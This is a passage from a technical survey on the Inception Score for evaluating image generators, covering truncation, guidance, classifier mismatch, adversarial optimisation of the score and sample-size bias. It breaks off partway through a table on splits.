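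Researchers can make a generator do this deliberately with a technique called truncation. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, a large GAN that generates images of a specified class, and used truncation to control its output. During training, the generator's random input is a list of 120 or more numbers drawn from a normal distribution. When generating images, the researchers set a threshold and redraw any number that falls beyond it. Lowering the threshold keeps the inputs closer to the centre of the distribution, which makes the pictures cleaner and more typical but also more alike.

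Brock and colleagues state that the Inception Score does not penalise lack of variety in generators of this kind, and that lowering the truncation threshold therefore raises the score directly. At a resolution of 256 × 256, BigGAN-deep, the deeper version of their network, scores 171 without truncation, compared with 233 for the ImageNet validation photographs. Under heavy truncation, with the same weights, it scores 317, but its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better) worsens from 6.9 to 27.

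A GAN of this kind therefore has a range of Inception Scores, and the researcher chooses among them. The BigGAN paper's headline score was 166.5 at 128 × 128, where the previous record was 52.5. Brock and colleagues set the truncation so that the score matched that of real validation images. Without truncation, it was 124.5. Matching the real images' score is more defensible than maximising it, and they reported several settings side by side. But finding that target requires real images, and one of the score's main conveniences is that it can be computed without them.

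On some data sets, truncation raises the score only up to a point. When Brock and colleagues trained on a far larger collection with 8,500 broader labels, the score usually peaked at moderate truncation. They suspect this is partly because images with the same label vary more in that collection.

### Training a classifier on the generated images

How much does the lost variety matter? Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, measured its cost with a practical task. If a generator has captured the real data, then its images should be as good as real ones for teaching a classifier. Their test has three steps:

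1. Replace every photograph in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class.
2. Train a new classifier from scratch on the generated images. They used ResNet-50, a standard network.
3. Measure its accuracy on the real validation photographs.

The result is the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). Top-1 accuracy counts a prediction as right if the classifier's first choice is the correct class, and top-5 accuracy if the correct class is among its first five. The idea was not new, and Ravuri and Vinyals count at least four independent discoveries. Lesort and colleagues had run a similar test on small greyscale images of digits and clothes, and found that none of their generators could fully replace the real data. Ravuri and Vinyals applied the test to the strongest image generators of the time and compared CAS with the generators' existing scores.

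They first generated training sets of 256 × 256 images from BigGAN-deep at eight truncation settings. A low setting means a tight threshold and little variety.

| Training images | Truncation | IS | FID | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 0.20 | 339 | 20.8 | 5.1% |
| BigGAN-deep | 0.42 | 325 | 15.9 | 13.3% |
| BigGAN-deep | 0.50 | 316 | 14.4 | 15.7% |
| BigGAN-deep | 0.60 | 300 | 12.4 | 25.5% |
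| BigGAN-deep | 0.80 | 259 | 9.2 | 32.9% |
| BigGAN-deep | 1.00 | 215 | 7.4 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep | 1.50 | 109 | 11.8 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep | 2.00 | 50 | 28.7 | 41.0% |
| Real photographs | – | 332 | 2.5 | 73.1% |

The generated images with the highest Inception Score make the worst training set. At a truncation of 0.20 they score 339, slightly above real photographs, but a classifier trained on them labels only about one in twenty real photographs correctly. At a truncation of 1.50, the score is two thirds lower and the accuracy is more than eight times as high. Across the eight truncation settings, the correlation between the Inception Score and top-1 accuracy is −0.86. Ravuri and Vinyals attribute this to the lack of variety within each class, since a classifier that has seen only typical examples of a class may fail on the rest.

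The real photographs score 332 here, where Ravuri and Vinyals used the ImageNet training images, and 233 in the BigGAN paper, where Brock and colleagues used the validation images. The Inception network learned from the training images, which presumably makes it more confident about them. BigGAN-deep scores higher than the real validation images at a much milder truncation, between 0.80 and 1.00.

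The −0.86 correlation comes from eight points on one network, where truncation changes both quantities, so it describes a single trade-off curve. It doesn't imply that a higher Inception Score predicts a worse classifier across unrelated models. The relation also doesn't hold at the loose end of the curve, where moving the truncation value from 1.50 to 2.00 lowers both the score and the accuracy. The FID is no better as a predictor on this test. Because lower FID is better, a good predictor would have a strong negative correlation with accuracy, but the FID's correlation was 0.16.

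Ravuri and Vinyals then compared different kinds of generator, using BigGAN-deep at the truncation level that worked best for this task. VQ-VAE-2 compresses each image into a grid of discrete codes, learns which grids are likely, and decodes new grids into images. Like VQ-VAE-2, HAM (Hierarchical Autoregressive Model) builds its images piece by piece.

| Training images | Resolution | IS | FID | Top-1 accuracy |
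|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 256 × 256 | 109 | 11.8 | 42.7% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 × 256 | 43 | 38.1 | 54.8% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 × 128 | 71 | 4.2 | 40.6% |
| HAM | 128 × 128 | 17 | 46.1 | 54.1% |

The GAN scores far better on both metrics, but the classifier is more than 12 percentage points more accurate when trained on images from the GAN's rivals. This is stronger evidence than the truncation curve because the models are unrelated, though it covers only three models. The result partly reversed on CIFAR-10, where two GANs gave accuracies of 72% and 76%, compared with 64% for PixelCNN, an older autoregressive model.

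In another experiment, Ravuri and Vinyals tested how small changes to an image affect the score. They used VQ-VAE-2 to compress and decode the ImageNet training set, producing reconstructions that look nearly identical to the originals. The Inception Score dropped from 332 to 204, and the FID rose from 2.5 to 8.7. BigGAN-deep at a truncation of 1.00 beats the reconstructions on both measures. But a classifier trained on the reconstructions reached a top-1 accuracy of 69.9%, close to the 73.1% from real photographs, while one trained on BigGAN-deep's images reached 39.1%.

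Ravuri and Vinyals conclude that the two metrics heavily penalise models that are not GANs and are unsuitable for comparing different families of models. The slightly lower accuracy shows that the reconstructions are imperfect, and the Inception network is evidently sensitive to the detail that compression removes. But a metric that ranks near-copies of real photographs below a GAN's output gives that detail far more weight than a person would.

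The test also shows failures in individual classes that an average would hide. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images misclassified every real validation photograph in four classes: balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula. In six classes, including red fox and strawberry, it did slightly better than a classifier trained on real images. Training on VQ-VAE-2's images left no class at zero accuracy and gave higher accuracy than training on BigGAN-deep's in 87.6% of classes. The Inception Score cannot give the same breakdown because it never compares the generated images in a class with real ones.

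Ravuri and Vinyals describe several weaknesses of CAS itself. A generator that produces realistic images part of the time and unrelated noise the rest could still train a good classifier, because the classifier would learn from the realistic images. Accuracy records only which class the classifier ranks first, so giving the correct class a probability of 51% counts the same as giving it 100%. A generator that replays memorised training images would score as well as the real data. All three problems make CAS too generous, so a low score is more informative than a high one. The test is also expensive. In 2019 it took ten hours of computing for about $15, or 45 minutes for about $85.

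CAS does not settle which images are best for every purpose, either. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real training set instead of replacing it, the tightly truncated BigGAN-deep samples did best, raising top-5 accuracy by roughly 0.2 percentage points at some of the lowest truncation settings. VQ-VAE-2's images did worse. Clean, typical pictures seem to do less harm when the real photographs already supply the variety. A person who wants one good picture of a fox may not mind that the generator makes few kinds of fox. But the Inception Score rises as variety disappears, so it does not reveal the loss.

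### Guidance in diffusion models

Diffusion models have no direct equivalent of truncation, because reducing the noise they use produces blurry, poor images. Researchers use guidance instead, which has much the same effect on the Inception Score.

The earlier form, classifier guidance, came from Dhariwal and Nichol in 2021. At each step, an extra classifier looks at the unfinished image, and the sampler shifts it in the direction that makes the classifier more confident of the requested class c. For an image x, the result is approximately a sample from a distribution proportional to

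p(x|c) × p(c|x)^w

where w sets the strength. Images that a classifier finds easy become more common, and the rest become rarer. The Inception Score rewards images that a classifier finds easy, so it rises almost by construction.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, obtained the same effect without the extra classifier. Salimans was also the first author of the paper that introduced the Inception Score. They suspected that classifier guidance might be doing well on classifier-based metrics simply because it resembles an attack on a classifier. Their method trains one network with the class label and, some of the time, without it. When generating, the network predicts the noise in the unfinished image twice, once with the label and once without, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

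(1 + w) × prediction with label − w × prediction without label

At w = 0 this is ordinary sampling. Larger values push the image further towards whatever distinguishes the requested class from images in general. Ho and Salimans tried strengths from 0 to 4 on ImageNet at 128 × 128, generating 50,000 images for each. These are the results with 256 sampling steps:

| Guidance strength w | FID | IS |
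|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

Real validation photographs have an Inception Score of about 166 at this resolution. Strong guidance raises the model's score to roughly two and a half times that, while its FID gets nearly nine times worse than at its best. As w increases, the randomly chosen samples in the paper become less varied but individually better, and the strongly guided ones have saturated colours.

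The high scores do not depend on images built to fool a classifier, because no classifier takes part in the sampling. In Ho and Salimans's two-dimensional example with three classes, each class moves away from the others and contracts into a smaller region as guidance increases. Barratt and Sharma's one-dimensional generators improved their score in a similar way, by moving their samples away from the overlap between classes and towards places where the classifier gives one class a high probability.

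The table gives one reason to keep the Inception Score alongside the FID. The settings w = 0 and w = 1 have similar FIDs, 7.27 and 7.86, although w = 0 has too little guidance and w = 1 too much. The Inception Score shows the difference, because it is 82 at w = 0 and 298 at w = 1, below and above the score of real images. This comparison is useful, but simply choosing the setting with the highest Inception Score would lead to w = 4.

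Matching the Inception Score of real images doesn't guarantee a good match to the data, though. BigGAN-deep, truncated to score 166.5 at the same resolution, has almost the same Inception Score as the diffusion model at w = 0.3, but its FID of 7.4 is three times as high.

Ho and Salimans warn that losing diversity may do harm where parts of the data are already underrepresented. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) later confirmed the loss directly by deriving a measure of the diversity that guidance removes. On 100 ImageNet classes, the measure's rank correlation with the Vendi score, a separate measure of diversity, was between 0.75 and 0.79. On FLUX.2, a recent text-to-image model, the measure follows the visible loss of variety as guidance gets stronger.

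### Scores above real images today

Strong ImageNet generators now routinely get higher Inception Scores than real images. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reports a model that needs only a few sampling steps and has an Inception Score of 282.0, against the 233 that Brock and colleagues measured for validation photographs at the same resolution. The model's FID of 1.11 is excellent by current standards, but its 21% higher Inception Score does not mean that its images are 21% better than photographs.

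*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* tested MeanFlow, a model designed to generate images in one step, at 25 steps with two guidance settings. At a strength of 7.0, its Inception Score was 346 and its FID was 25.1. With guidance tuned for the model, the Inception Score fell to 205, but the FID improved to 7.7. Choosing between the settings by Inception Score would have favored the one whose images are much further from the real photographs.

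Two other metrics in that benchmark were also slightly higher with the stronger guidance: the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text description (31.5 against 29.9), and Pick, which predicts human preference (20.5 against 19.8). Both score each image separately, so they may correctly show that the average image improved, but they can't detect that the images have become more alike.

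Current papers mostly use the Inception Score alongside the FID. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) plots both across a range of guidance strengths, so readers can compare trade-off curves. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports its metrics for 50,000 real validation images as a reference, which at least lets readers see when a generator scores better than real images. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) uses the ImageNet metrics mainly to compare ways of guiding the same model. It does not treat a difference in Inception Score between two models as evidence that either is better, partly because its two models' scores come from different versions of the Inception network.

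## Dependence on a classifier trained on ImageNet

An image affects the Inception Score only through the 1,000 class probabilities that the Inception network assigns to it. These probabilities mostly reflect what is in the picture for photographs like those in ImageNet, but often don't for other images. They also change from one version of the network to another.

### Labels that do not fit the images

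The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. When Barratt and Sharma ran the Inception network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, its ten most frequent labels were moving van, sorrel, container ship, airliner, threshing machine, hartebeest, amphibian, Japanese spaniel, fox squirrel and milk can. They concluded that p(y), one of the two distributions the score compares, is far from correct for these images.

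The ten ImageNet classes that Inception predicts most often for CIFAR-10 fit the dataset a little better than *A Note on the Inception Score* suggests. The paper takes sorrel to be the garden herb, but in ImageNet it is a reddish-brown horse, the closest match for CIFAR-10's horses. Hartebeest, an African antelope, is a reasonable label for a deer, because ImageNet has no deer class. If such near matches count, six of the ten labels are sensible. The ImageNet class amphibian is an amphibious vehicle, so it does not match CIFAR-10's frogs. Nothing in CIFAR-10 resembles a milk can, and the list has no label for a bird, cat or frog.

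Barratt and Sharma also measured how uncertain the network's predictions are for single images. They report the average entropy of p(y|x) in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats), and raising 2 to that power gives the effective number of labels per image.

| Images | Average entropy of p(y\|x) | Effective labels per image |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 1.97 bits | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 training photographs | 4.66 bits | 25 |
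| Random pixels | 6.51 bits | 91 |

The Inception Score treats low entropy in the predicted labels as the sign of a clear object, but the classifier's predictions for CIFAR-10's real photographs of cats and trucks don't have low entropy. Entropy over 1,000 classes can reach 9.97 bits, and the average for CIFAR-10 is closer to the average for random pixels than to the average for ImageNet photographs.

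Part of the explanation is that ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds, and a dog's breed is rarely recognizable in a photograph of 32 × 32 pixels. The network may assign nearly all its probability to dogs but spread it over many breeds. If it spreads the probability evenly over 25 of them, the entropy is 4.64 bits, almost exactly the CIFAR-10 average.

This spreading lowers the score less than one would expect from the entropies. If the network spread its prediction for each image evenly over 25 labels, and each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had its own 25, the batch would cover 250 labels. The score would be 250 / 25, or 10, the same as with a perfect ten-class classifier. The real photographs are close to this case. They score about 10 to 11, depending on the network, which at 25 labels per image gives roughly 250 to 285 labels for the whole set.

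The larger problem is that ImageNet's categories determine how much each improvement raises the score, a weighting nobody chose for judging CIFAR-10 generators. Suppose a generator starts from that score of 10 and then learns to draw sharper dogs, so that the network confidently assigns each dog to one of the 25 breeds. The score rises to 13.8, although nine of the ten classes have not changed. ImageNet has only three kinds of frog. If the frogs' probability starts out spread over those three labels, an equal improvement in the frogs would raise the score from 10 to just 11.2.

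Researchers have applied the Inception Score to images of bedrooms, flowers and celebrity faces, and Barratt and Sharma consider the results misleading. They credit the point to Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Approaches for Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks*. ImageNet has no class for faces or bedrooms, so the network labels these pictures by whatever else they contain, such as sunglasses, wigs, bow ties, quilts or four-poster beds, which do have classes. A face generator could therefore raise its score by adding accessories, while one that produced excellent plain portraits of many different people might score close to 1.

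### The same images scored by different networks

Training involves random choices, so two training runs of the same network end with different weights. This hardly changes the classification accuracy, but it can change the Inception Score. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three versions of the Inception network, one each from the neural network libraries TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras.

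| Network | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | IS of CIFAR-10 images | IS of ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow scoring code | 75.6% | 11.24 ± 0.11 | 63.0 ± 8.3 |
| Inception v3 in PyTorch | 77.2% | 9.74 ± 0.15 | 63.7 ± 7.9 |
| Inception v3 in Keras | 77.7% | 10.85 ± 0.18 | 65.9 ± 8.6 |

The CIFAR-10 photographs score 15% higher with the TensorFlow network than with the PyTorch one. The two copies of Inception v3 differ by only half a percentage point in accuracy, but by 11.5% in their CIFAR-10 scores.

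These gaps are large compared with the improvements researchers were reporting. Some neighbouring entries in the CIFAR-10 table of *Progressive Growing of GANs* differ by only half a percent, and virtual batch normalisation raised the score of Salimans and colleagues' GAN by 7%. If changing the network affects the scores of generated images as it does those of real ones, switching from the PyTorch network to the TensorFlow one would raise the score by about twice as much with no change to the generator. Comparisons between research groups, like those in the table, therefore depend on every group having used the same network. This includes comparisons in papers such as *Adversarial Training of Variational Auto-encoders for High Fidelity Image Generation* (2018), which used CIFAR-10 scores to claim a significant improvement over BEGAN, a rival GAN.

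In the table, the TensorFlow network gives the highest of the three scores for CIFAR-10 and the lowest for ImageNet, so changing the network does not seem to multiply all scores by the same constant. Even if a group scores all its models with one network, a different network could reverse the order of two generators with similar scores. Barratt and Sharma did not test this on actual generators.

The experiment in "A Note on the Inception Score" doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The paper describes its TensorFlow network as Inception v2, so that network differs in design from the other two networks tested, and software libraries can also differ in how they resize images. Even the version number is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere describes the Inception Score as using Inception v3. The table does show that an Inception Score means little unless the exact network and code are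 known.

The ImageNet column also looks wrong because its scores, about 65, are too low. An entropy of 1.97 bits, or about four labels per image, implies a score of about 255 for photographs spread evenly over 1,000 classes, and Brock and colleagues measured 233 for validation photographs. The code may have read the photographs in order of class. Each split of 5,000 would then contain only 100 classes, which would lower the score and could also explain the large differences between splits. The comparison between networks still holds, because all three scored the same photographs.

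Barratt and Sharma also found errors in the most commonly used scoring code. For example, its Inception network has 1,008 outputs, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The effect is probably small, because a trained classifier should give little probability to outputs that are never the right answer. But a standard 1,000-class network is therefore a different classifier, and swapping it in may shift the scores as in the table.

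### Images built to score high

Since the score depends only on the network's outputs, anyone with access to the network can work backwards from the outputs they want. Barratt and Sharma described a simple way to do this:

1. Take a starting image x, such as random pixels, and choose a target class j.
2. Calculate the gradient of p(y = j|x), which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would make class j more probable.
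3. Move every pixel value by 0.001 in the helpful direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a hundred times, and output the result.
5. Use the next class for the next image, and return to the first class after the 1,000th.

In symbols, step 3 is

x ← x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ p(y = j|x) )

with ε = 0.001. Because the classes take turns, the batch covers all 1,000 labels evenly, and the gradient steps make the network nearly certain of each label. These are the two conditions for a perfect score.

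Images the procedure produced from random pixels scored 986 out of a possible 1,000. Barratt and Sharma then applied it to the outputs of a Wasserstein GAN, a GAN with a modified training objective, which they had trained on CIFAR-10. Real CIFAR-10 photographs score about 11. The altered images scored about 900 but looked no more like photographs than the GAN's original output.

The procedure is a standard way of making adversarial examples. No pixel value can change by more than 0.1 in total, but an image contains thousands of pixel values, and small changes that all favour the same class add up to a large change in the output. Training the network to classify real photographs does little to make its output sensible for images that no camera would produce.

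Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, confirmed that bad images can be optimised for high scores and showed that real photographs can be altered to get low ones. For the high scores, they started from noise, gave each image a random target label and followed the gradient for 100 steps. For the low scores, they changed the photographs' pixels to push the network away from its predicted label. They capped the change in any pixel value at 0.005 or 0.01, which is too little to see.

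| Images | IS, CIFAR-10 | IS, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.54 | 250.74 |
| Real photographs, changes up to 0.005 | 2.62 | 3.08 |
| Real photographs, changes up to 0.01 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| Optimised noise | 94.87 | 136.82 |

Invisible changes to real ImageNet photographs cut their Inception Score from 251 to 3. Optimised noise scored eight times as high as real CIFAR-10 photographs, but at ImageNet's size it scored only about half as high as the real photographs. Alfarra and colleagues manipulated the Fréchet Inception Distance in similar ways.

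These experiments show worst cases, in which someone optimises the score by using the network's gradients to search for changes to the images. A GAN or diffusion model trained in the usual way performs no such search, so it is unlikely to produce adversarial images by accident.

### Choosing models by their score

Salimans and colleagues warned in 2016 against optimising the score directly, and Barratt and Sharma extend the warning to indirect optimisation. Researchers often use the score to decide when to stop training, which settings to use or which network design to keep. Each of these choices favours generators whose images score well with the Inception network, whether or not the images are better. Barratt and Sharma argue that a whole field applies the same pressure when it publishes and builds on the highest-scoring models.

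Selecting models by Inception Score pushes in the same direction as the gradient procedure, but far more weakly. Picking the best of 100 saved models gives as much information about the classifier as seven yes-or-no answers, while the gradient procedure gets a separate answer for every pixel value at each of its 100 steps. Barratt and Sharma expect the field-wide effect to matter only if it continues for a long time, and they report no experiment in which selection alone produced adversarial images.

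Choosing the saved version of a generator with the highest score can also overstate its quality, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose 100 saved versions are equally good, and their scores vary around 8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest will average about 8.25, which looks like an improvement over a rival at 8.0. With ten saved versions, the highest will average about 8.15. Betzalel and colleagues found that the score can jump between saved versions of a model that has hardly changed, so this situation is realistic.

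A researcher who tunes truncation or guidance for the highest Inception Score will also tend to choose a generator whose images vary little, even without adversarial examples.

### Training a classifier on the data in question

Barratt and Sharma conclude that researchers should use the original score only for ImageNet generators. For any other data set, they recommend calculating the score with a new classifier trained on that data. Zhou and colleagues had recommended the same after finding that the Inception network spreads CIFAR-10 images unevenly over ImageNet's labels. In 2017, Rosca and colleagues calculated the score with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which misclassified 5.5% of the test images (the paper gives this figure as the accuracy, evidently by mistake).

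Using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 fixes the label mismatch. It can't assign ImageNet labels such as "milk can", real photographs fall evenly into the ten classes, and improving the generated frogs counts for as much as improving the generated dogs. But this approach has several weaknesses, some of them serious.

Training a classifier on each data set makes scores harder to compare. If every research group trains its own, the score differences between networks that Barratt and Sharma measured will appear between papers, unless the field agrees on one set of weights for each data set. This may be why *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* reports the Inception Score with the usual ImageNet network, even though its own metric, the AM score, uses a classifier trained on each data set.

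It also requires labelled images, and many collections of bedroom or face images have no class labels. *Disentangling Latent Space for VAE by Label Relevant/Irrelevant Dimensions* (2018) avoided this problem for faces by using a network trained to recognise the people in VGGFace2, a large face collection. A set of generated faces then scores well if each face clearly resembles one of those people and the set covers many of them. This suits a generator meant to draw particular people, but not one meant to invent new faces, because a convincing face that resembles nobody in the collection lowers the score.

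The Inception Score also has a narrow range when there are few classes, because it cannot exceed the number of classes. Wang, Muszynski and colleagues (2026), in *Generative modelling powered by room-temperature polariton condensates*, trained GANs to turn a printed 0 or 1 into a handwritten one. They compared three sources of variation in the input. The first was a condensate, an optical device whose glow changes from one laser pulse to the next. The second was reflected laser images with computer-generated noise, and the third was printed digits with the same kind of noise. They calculated the Inception Score with a classifier trained on handwritten 0s and 1s, so the maximum score was 2. The table gives averages over four training runs.

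| Source of variation | Correct digit | IS | Similarity between outputs | Pixel variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensate | 100% | 1.9987 | 0.68 | 3,083 |
| Laser images with noise | 99.9% | 1.9992 | 0.79 | 1,732 |
| Printed digits with noise | 94.0% | 1.9727 | 0.70 | 2,783 |

All three Inception Scores are almost at the maximum. The generator trained on laser images has the highest, although it produces the least varied digits by both other measures. Wang and colleagues recognise that the Inception Score misses this loss of variety. Yet their abstract lists a better Inception Score among the condensate's advantages over the laser, while in their table the laser's score is higher by 0.0005.

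The score can also stay high when a generator draws the wrong digits. In one training run, the best saved version of the generator that started from noisy printed digits drew the wrong digit 28% of the time and still scored 1.94. Wang and colleagues chose which saved version to keep by multiplying the Inception Score by the share of correct digits. With scores this close to 2, the share of correct digits mostly determines the product.

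Replacing the classifier does not fix the score's other faults. The score still does not measure variety within a class, and it is still vulnerable to adversarial examples unless the classifier is trained to resist them. If the classifier was trained on the same images as the generator, it will tend to be more confident about those images than about new ones, so a generator that copies its training data could score higher than real photographs that neither network has seen.

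### Recent use outside ImageNet

Researchers still apply the Inception Score to images very unlike those in ImageNet. Mehwish, Shakir and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vanilla GAN, DCGAN, and WGAN Architectures for MRI Reconstruction*, compared three GANs that reconstruct medical scans of knees, hearts and brains. The basic GAN scored 2.9 and the other two scored 9.0 each, though a later passage gives 6.5 and 9.5. The researchers call the score an exploratory measure and acknowledge that it was not designed for greyscale medical images.

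A score of 9.0 is hard to interpret here. It implies that the network separates the scans as sharply as if it had sorted them into nine ImageNet labels, but ImageNet contains no scans, and the paper does not report which labels the network assigned. The score is also unnecessary for this task, because each reconstruction can be compared with the original scan. Mehwish and colleagues do this using standard measures of structural similarity and pixel error. These measures distinguish the two better GANs, which have structural similarities of 0.97 and 0.99 but the same Inception Score.

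The labels fit better in *Brain-Gen* (Aslam, Faiz and Malik, 2025), which tries to reproduce the picture a person is looking at from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Six people looked at 2,000 photographs from 40 ImageNet classes, so the Inception network had learned the relevant categories. The researchers trained an encoder on the recordings and used its output to steer Stable Diffusion 2, a public image generator. The resulting images scored 25.15, compared with 33.87 for GWIT, another system that uses a diffusion model.

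Aslam and colleagues point out that any generator of clear, varied images will get a high Inception Score, however little its images have to do with what the person saw, and they report the FID alongside it for this reason. A system that ignored the recordings and drew random ImageNet objects could beat both results, since it would have 1,000 classes to draw from instead of 40. Published scores on the benchmark have risen from 5.07 for an early GAN to 33.87, but much of the rise may come from the switch to powerful pretrained generators rather than from progress in reading brain signals. The score can still be informative within a single system. When Aslam and colleagues swapped in a much simpler encoder and kept the same generator, the score fell from 25.15 to 9.47, and the FID worsened from 81 to 246.

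A third group of papers keeps the formula and replaces the classifier with a network that has no classes. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to follow prompts more closely and used the Inception Score to check that its images stayed varied. They reasoned that a network trained only on ImageNet was too narrow to judge a generator trained on a far larger collection, so they used the image encoder of CLIP instead. CLIP is trained to turn an image and its matching caption into embeddings, or lists of numbers, that point in similar directions.

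Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, follow this approach and spell out the calculation. They apply a softmax to the embedding, which raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total:

p_k = e^(v_k) / Σ e^(v_j)

Here v_k is the k-th number in the embedding. The p_k values are positive and add up to 1, so the rest of the calculation can treat them as a label distribution. But p_k is not the probability of anything, because CLIP's training only concerns the angles between embeddings, and a single coordinate need not mean anything on its own. A classifier, by contrast, is trained to make output k large when the image belongs to class k.

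The resulting score depends on the orientation of CLIP's embeddings, which is arbitrary. Rotating all the image and caption embeddings together would leave every angle between them unchanged, so CLIP would match pictures with captions exactly as well as before, but the score would change. For example, if two images have the two-number embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the softmax gives them the distributions (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73), and the score is 1.12. Rotating both embeddings by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the score drops to 1.05.

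The score still reflects variety to some extent, since it falls to 1 if all the images have the same embedding, but how well it tracks variety in practice is less clear. Neupane and colleagues report scores between about 1.25 and 1.35, from 1,080 images per model, so the differences between models are a few hundredths. For five fine-tuning and guidance methods, they also measured variety with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, averaged over pairs made from the same prompt.

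| Method | CLIP-based IS | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | 1.3147 | 0.7531 |
| iADD | 1.3035 | 0.7693 |
| iADD + GRPO | 1.2942 | 0.7778 |
| BranchGRPO | 1.2917 | 0.7447 |
| DanceGRPO | 1.2750 | 0.7624 |

Higher values mean more variety in both columns. The two measures rank five of the ten pairs of methods in the same order and five in opposite orders, as expected by chance. The comparison is limited because LPIPS compares images within a prompt, the CLIP-based score pools images from all prompts, and there are only five methods. Still, the table doesn't support treating small differences in the CLIP-based score as differences in variety.

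Neupane and colleagues suggest that the score may not be a reliable measure of quality on one of their tasks, which rewards images whose lines converge correctly on a vanishing point. Their method raised both the reward and the score, possibly because the reward favours sharp, structured pictures. They asked people to compare the images instead.

CLIP can produce real class probabilities. A researcher writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", measures the similarity between an image's embedding and each caption's, and applies the softmax to these similarities. Rotating all the embeddings together would not change an Inception Score calculated this way, and the researcher could choose classes that suit the prompts instead of using ImageNet's.

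## Sample size, splits and software

Even with a suitable classifier, the Inception Score depends on choices unrelated to the generator, including how many images a researcher generates, how the scoring code divides them, and which software resizes them for the classifier.

### Why small samples score too low

The true p(y) is an average over every image the generator could make. The scoring code averages over a finite sample, and the entropy of that estimate is too low on average. Suppose a generator makes cats and dogs equally often and the classifier is always certain, so H(y) is ln 2, or 0.69. In a batch of two images, both show the same animal half the time, and the estimated entropy is 0. Otherwise there is one of each, and the estimate is ln 2. The average is 0.35, half the true value. Chance imbalances lower the estimate and nothing can raise it above ln 2, so the errors don't cancel.

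Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, proved that this happens in general. Their argument for two classes runs as follows:

1. Let P be the true average probability of class 1 over all the generator's images, and P̂ the average over a sample of N images.
2. The logarithm of the score on the sample is G(P̂) minus the average entropy of the images' label distributions, where G(u) = −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u) is the entropy of a two-class distribution.
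3. The average entropy is a plain average over random images, so it is correct on average for any N and adds no bias.
4. Write P̂ = P + η, where η is the sampling error. Expanding G around P gives G(P̂) ≈ G(P) + η G′(P) − η² / (2P(1 − P)).
5. Average over all possible samples. The error η averages zero, so its term vanishes. The average of η² is C/N, where C is the variance of the class 1 probability from image to image.

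The result is

E[ ln IS_N ] ≈ ln IS_∞ − C / ( 2N · P(1 − P) )

where IS_N is the score from N images and IS_∞ is the score from unlimited images. The bias is always downward and shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Its size depends on the generator through C and P. If the classifier gives every image a 50/50 prediction, C is zero and there is no bias. If it is certain of every image and the classes are balanced, C is ¼ and the loss is 1/(2N).

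With K classes, the same expansion gives a loss of

(1/2N) × Σ [ variance of p(y|x) across images / p(y) ]

summed over the classes y. When every label is certain, the sum comes to K − 1, which is also the most it can be. A perfect ImageNet generator, with 1,000 equally common classes that the network always recognises, therefore loses about 999/(2N) in ln IS. With 50,000 images it scores about 990 instead of 1,000. With 5,000 it scores about 905, and the smaller terms left out of the approximation bring that nearer to 900. A sample of 5,000 has only five images per class on average, so by chance some classes appear twice and others nine times.

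The usual procedure calculates a separate p(y) for each split of 5,000 images, so the score has the bias of a 5,000-image sample even though the total is larger. The perfect generator would therefore score about 905.

The bias differs between generators, so giving each one the same number of images doesn't make the comparison fair. Suppose generator A draws only 100 of the 1,000 classes, equally often, and the network recognises every image with certainty. Generator B draws all 1,000 classes equally often, but the network recognises only 67% of its images with certainty and gives all 1,000 labels equal probability for the rest.

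| Images used to estimate p(y) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99.0 | 95.7 |
| 50,000 | 99.9 | 101.6 |
| Unlimited | 100.0 | 102.3 |

B has the higher true score, but A wins when each p(y) comes from 5,000 images.

A finite sample lowers ln IS by at most about 999/(2N), which is about 10% of the score at 5,000 images and 1% at 50,000. This bias can't explain why one generator scores 20% above another, so Chong and Forsyth's conclusion that researchers should never compare generators by IS_N is too strong for large differences. Many published gaps, however, are far smaller than 20%.

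### Splits and the exponential

Barratt and Sharma object that the number of splits is an unnecessary parameter. They scored one set of 50,000 images with eight different numbers of splits, using the PyTorch network. They don't say which images they used, but the scores were near 10, so the images were probably CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Splits | Images per split | Mean score | Standard deviation |
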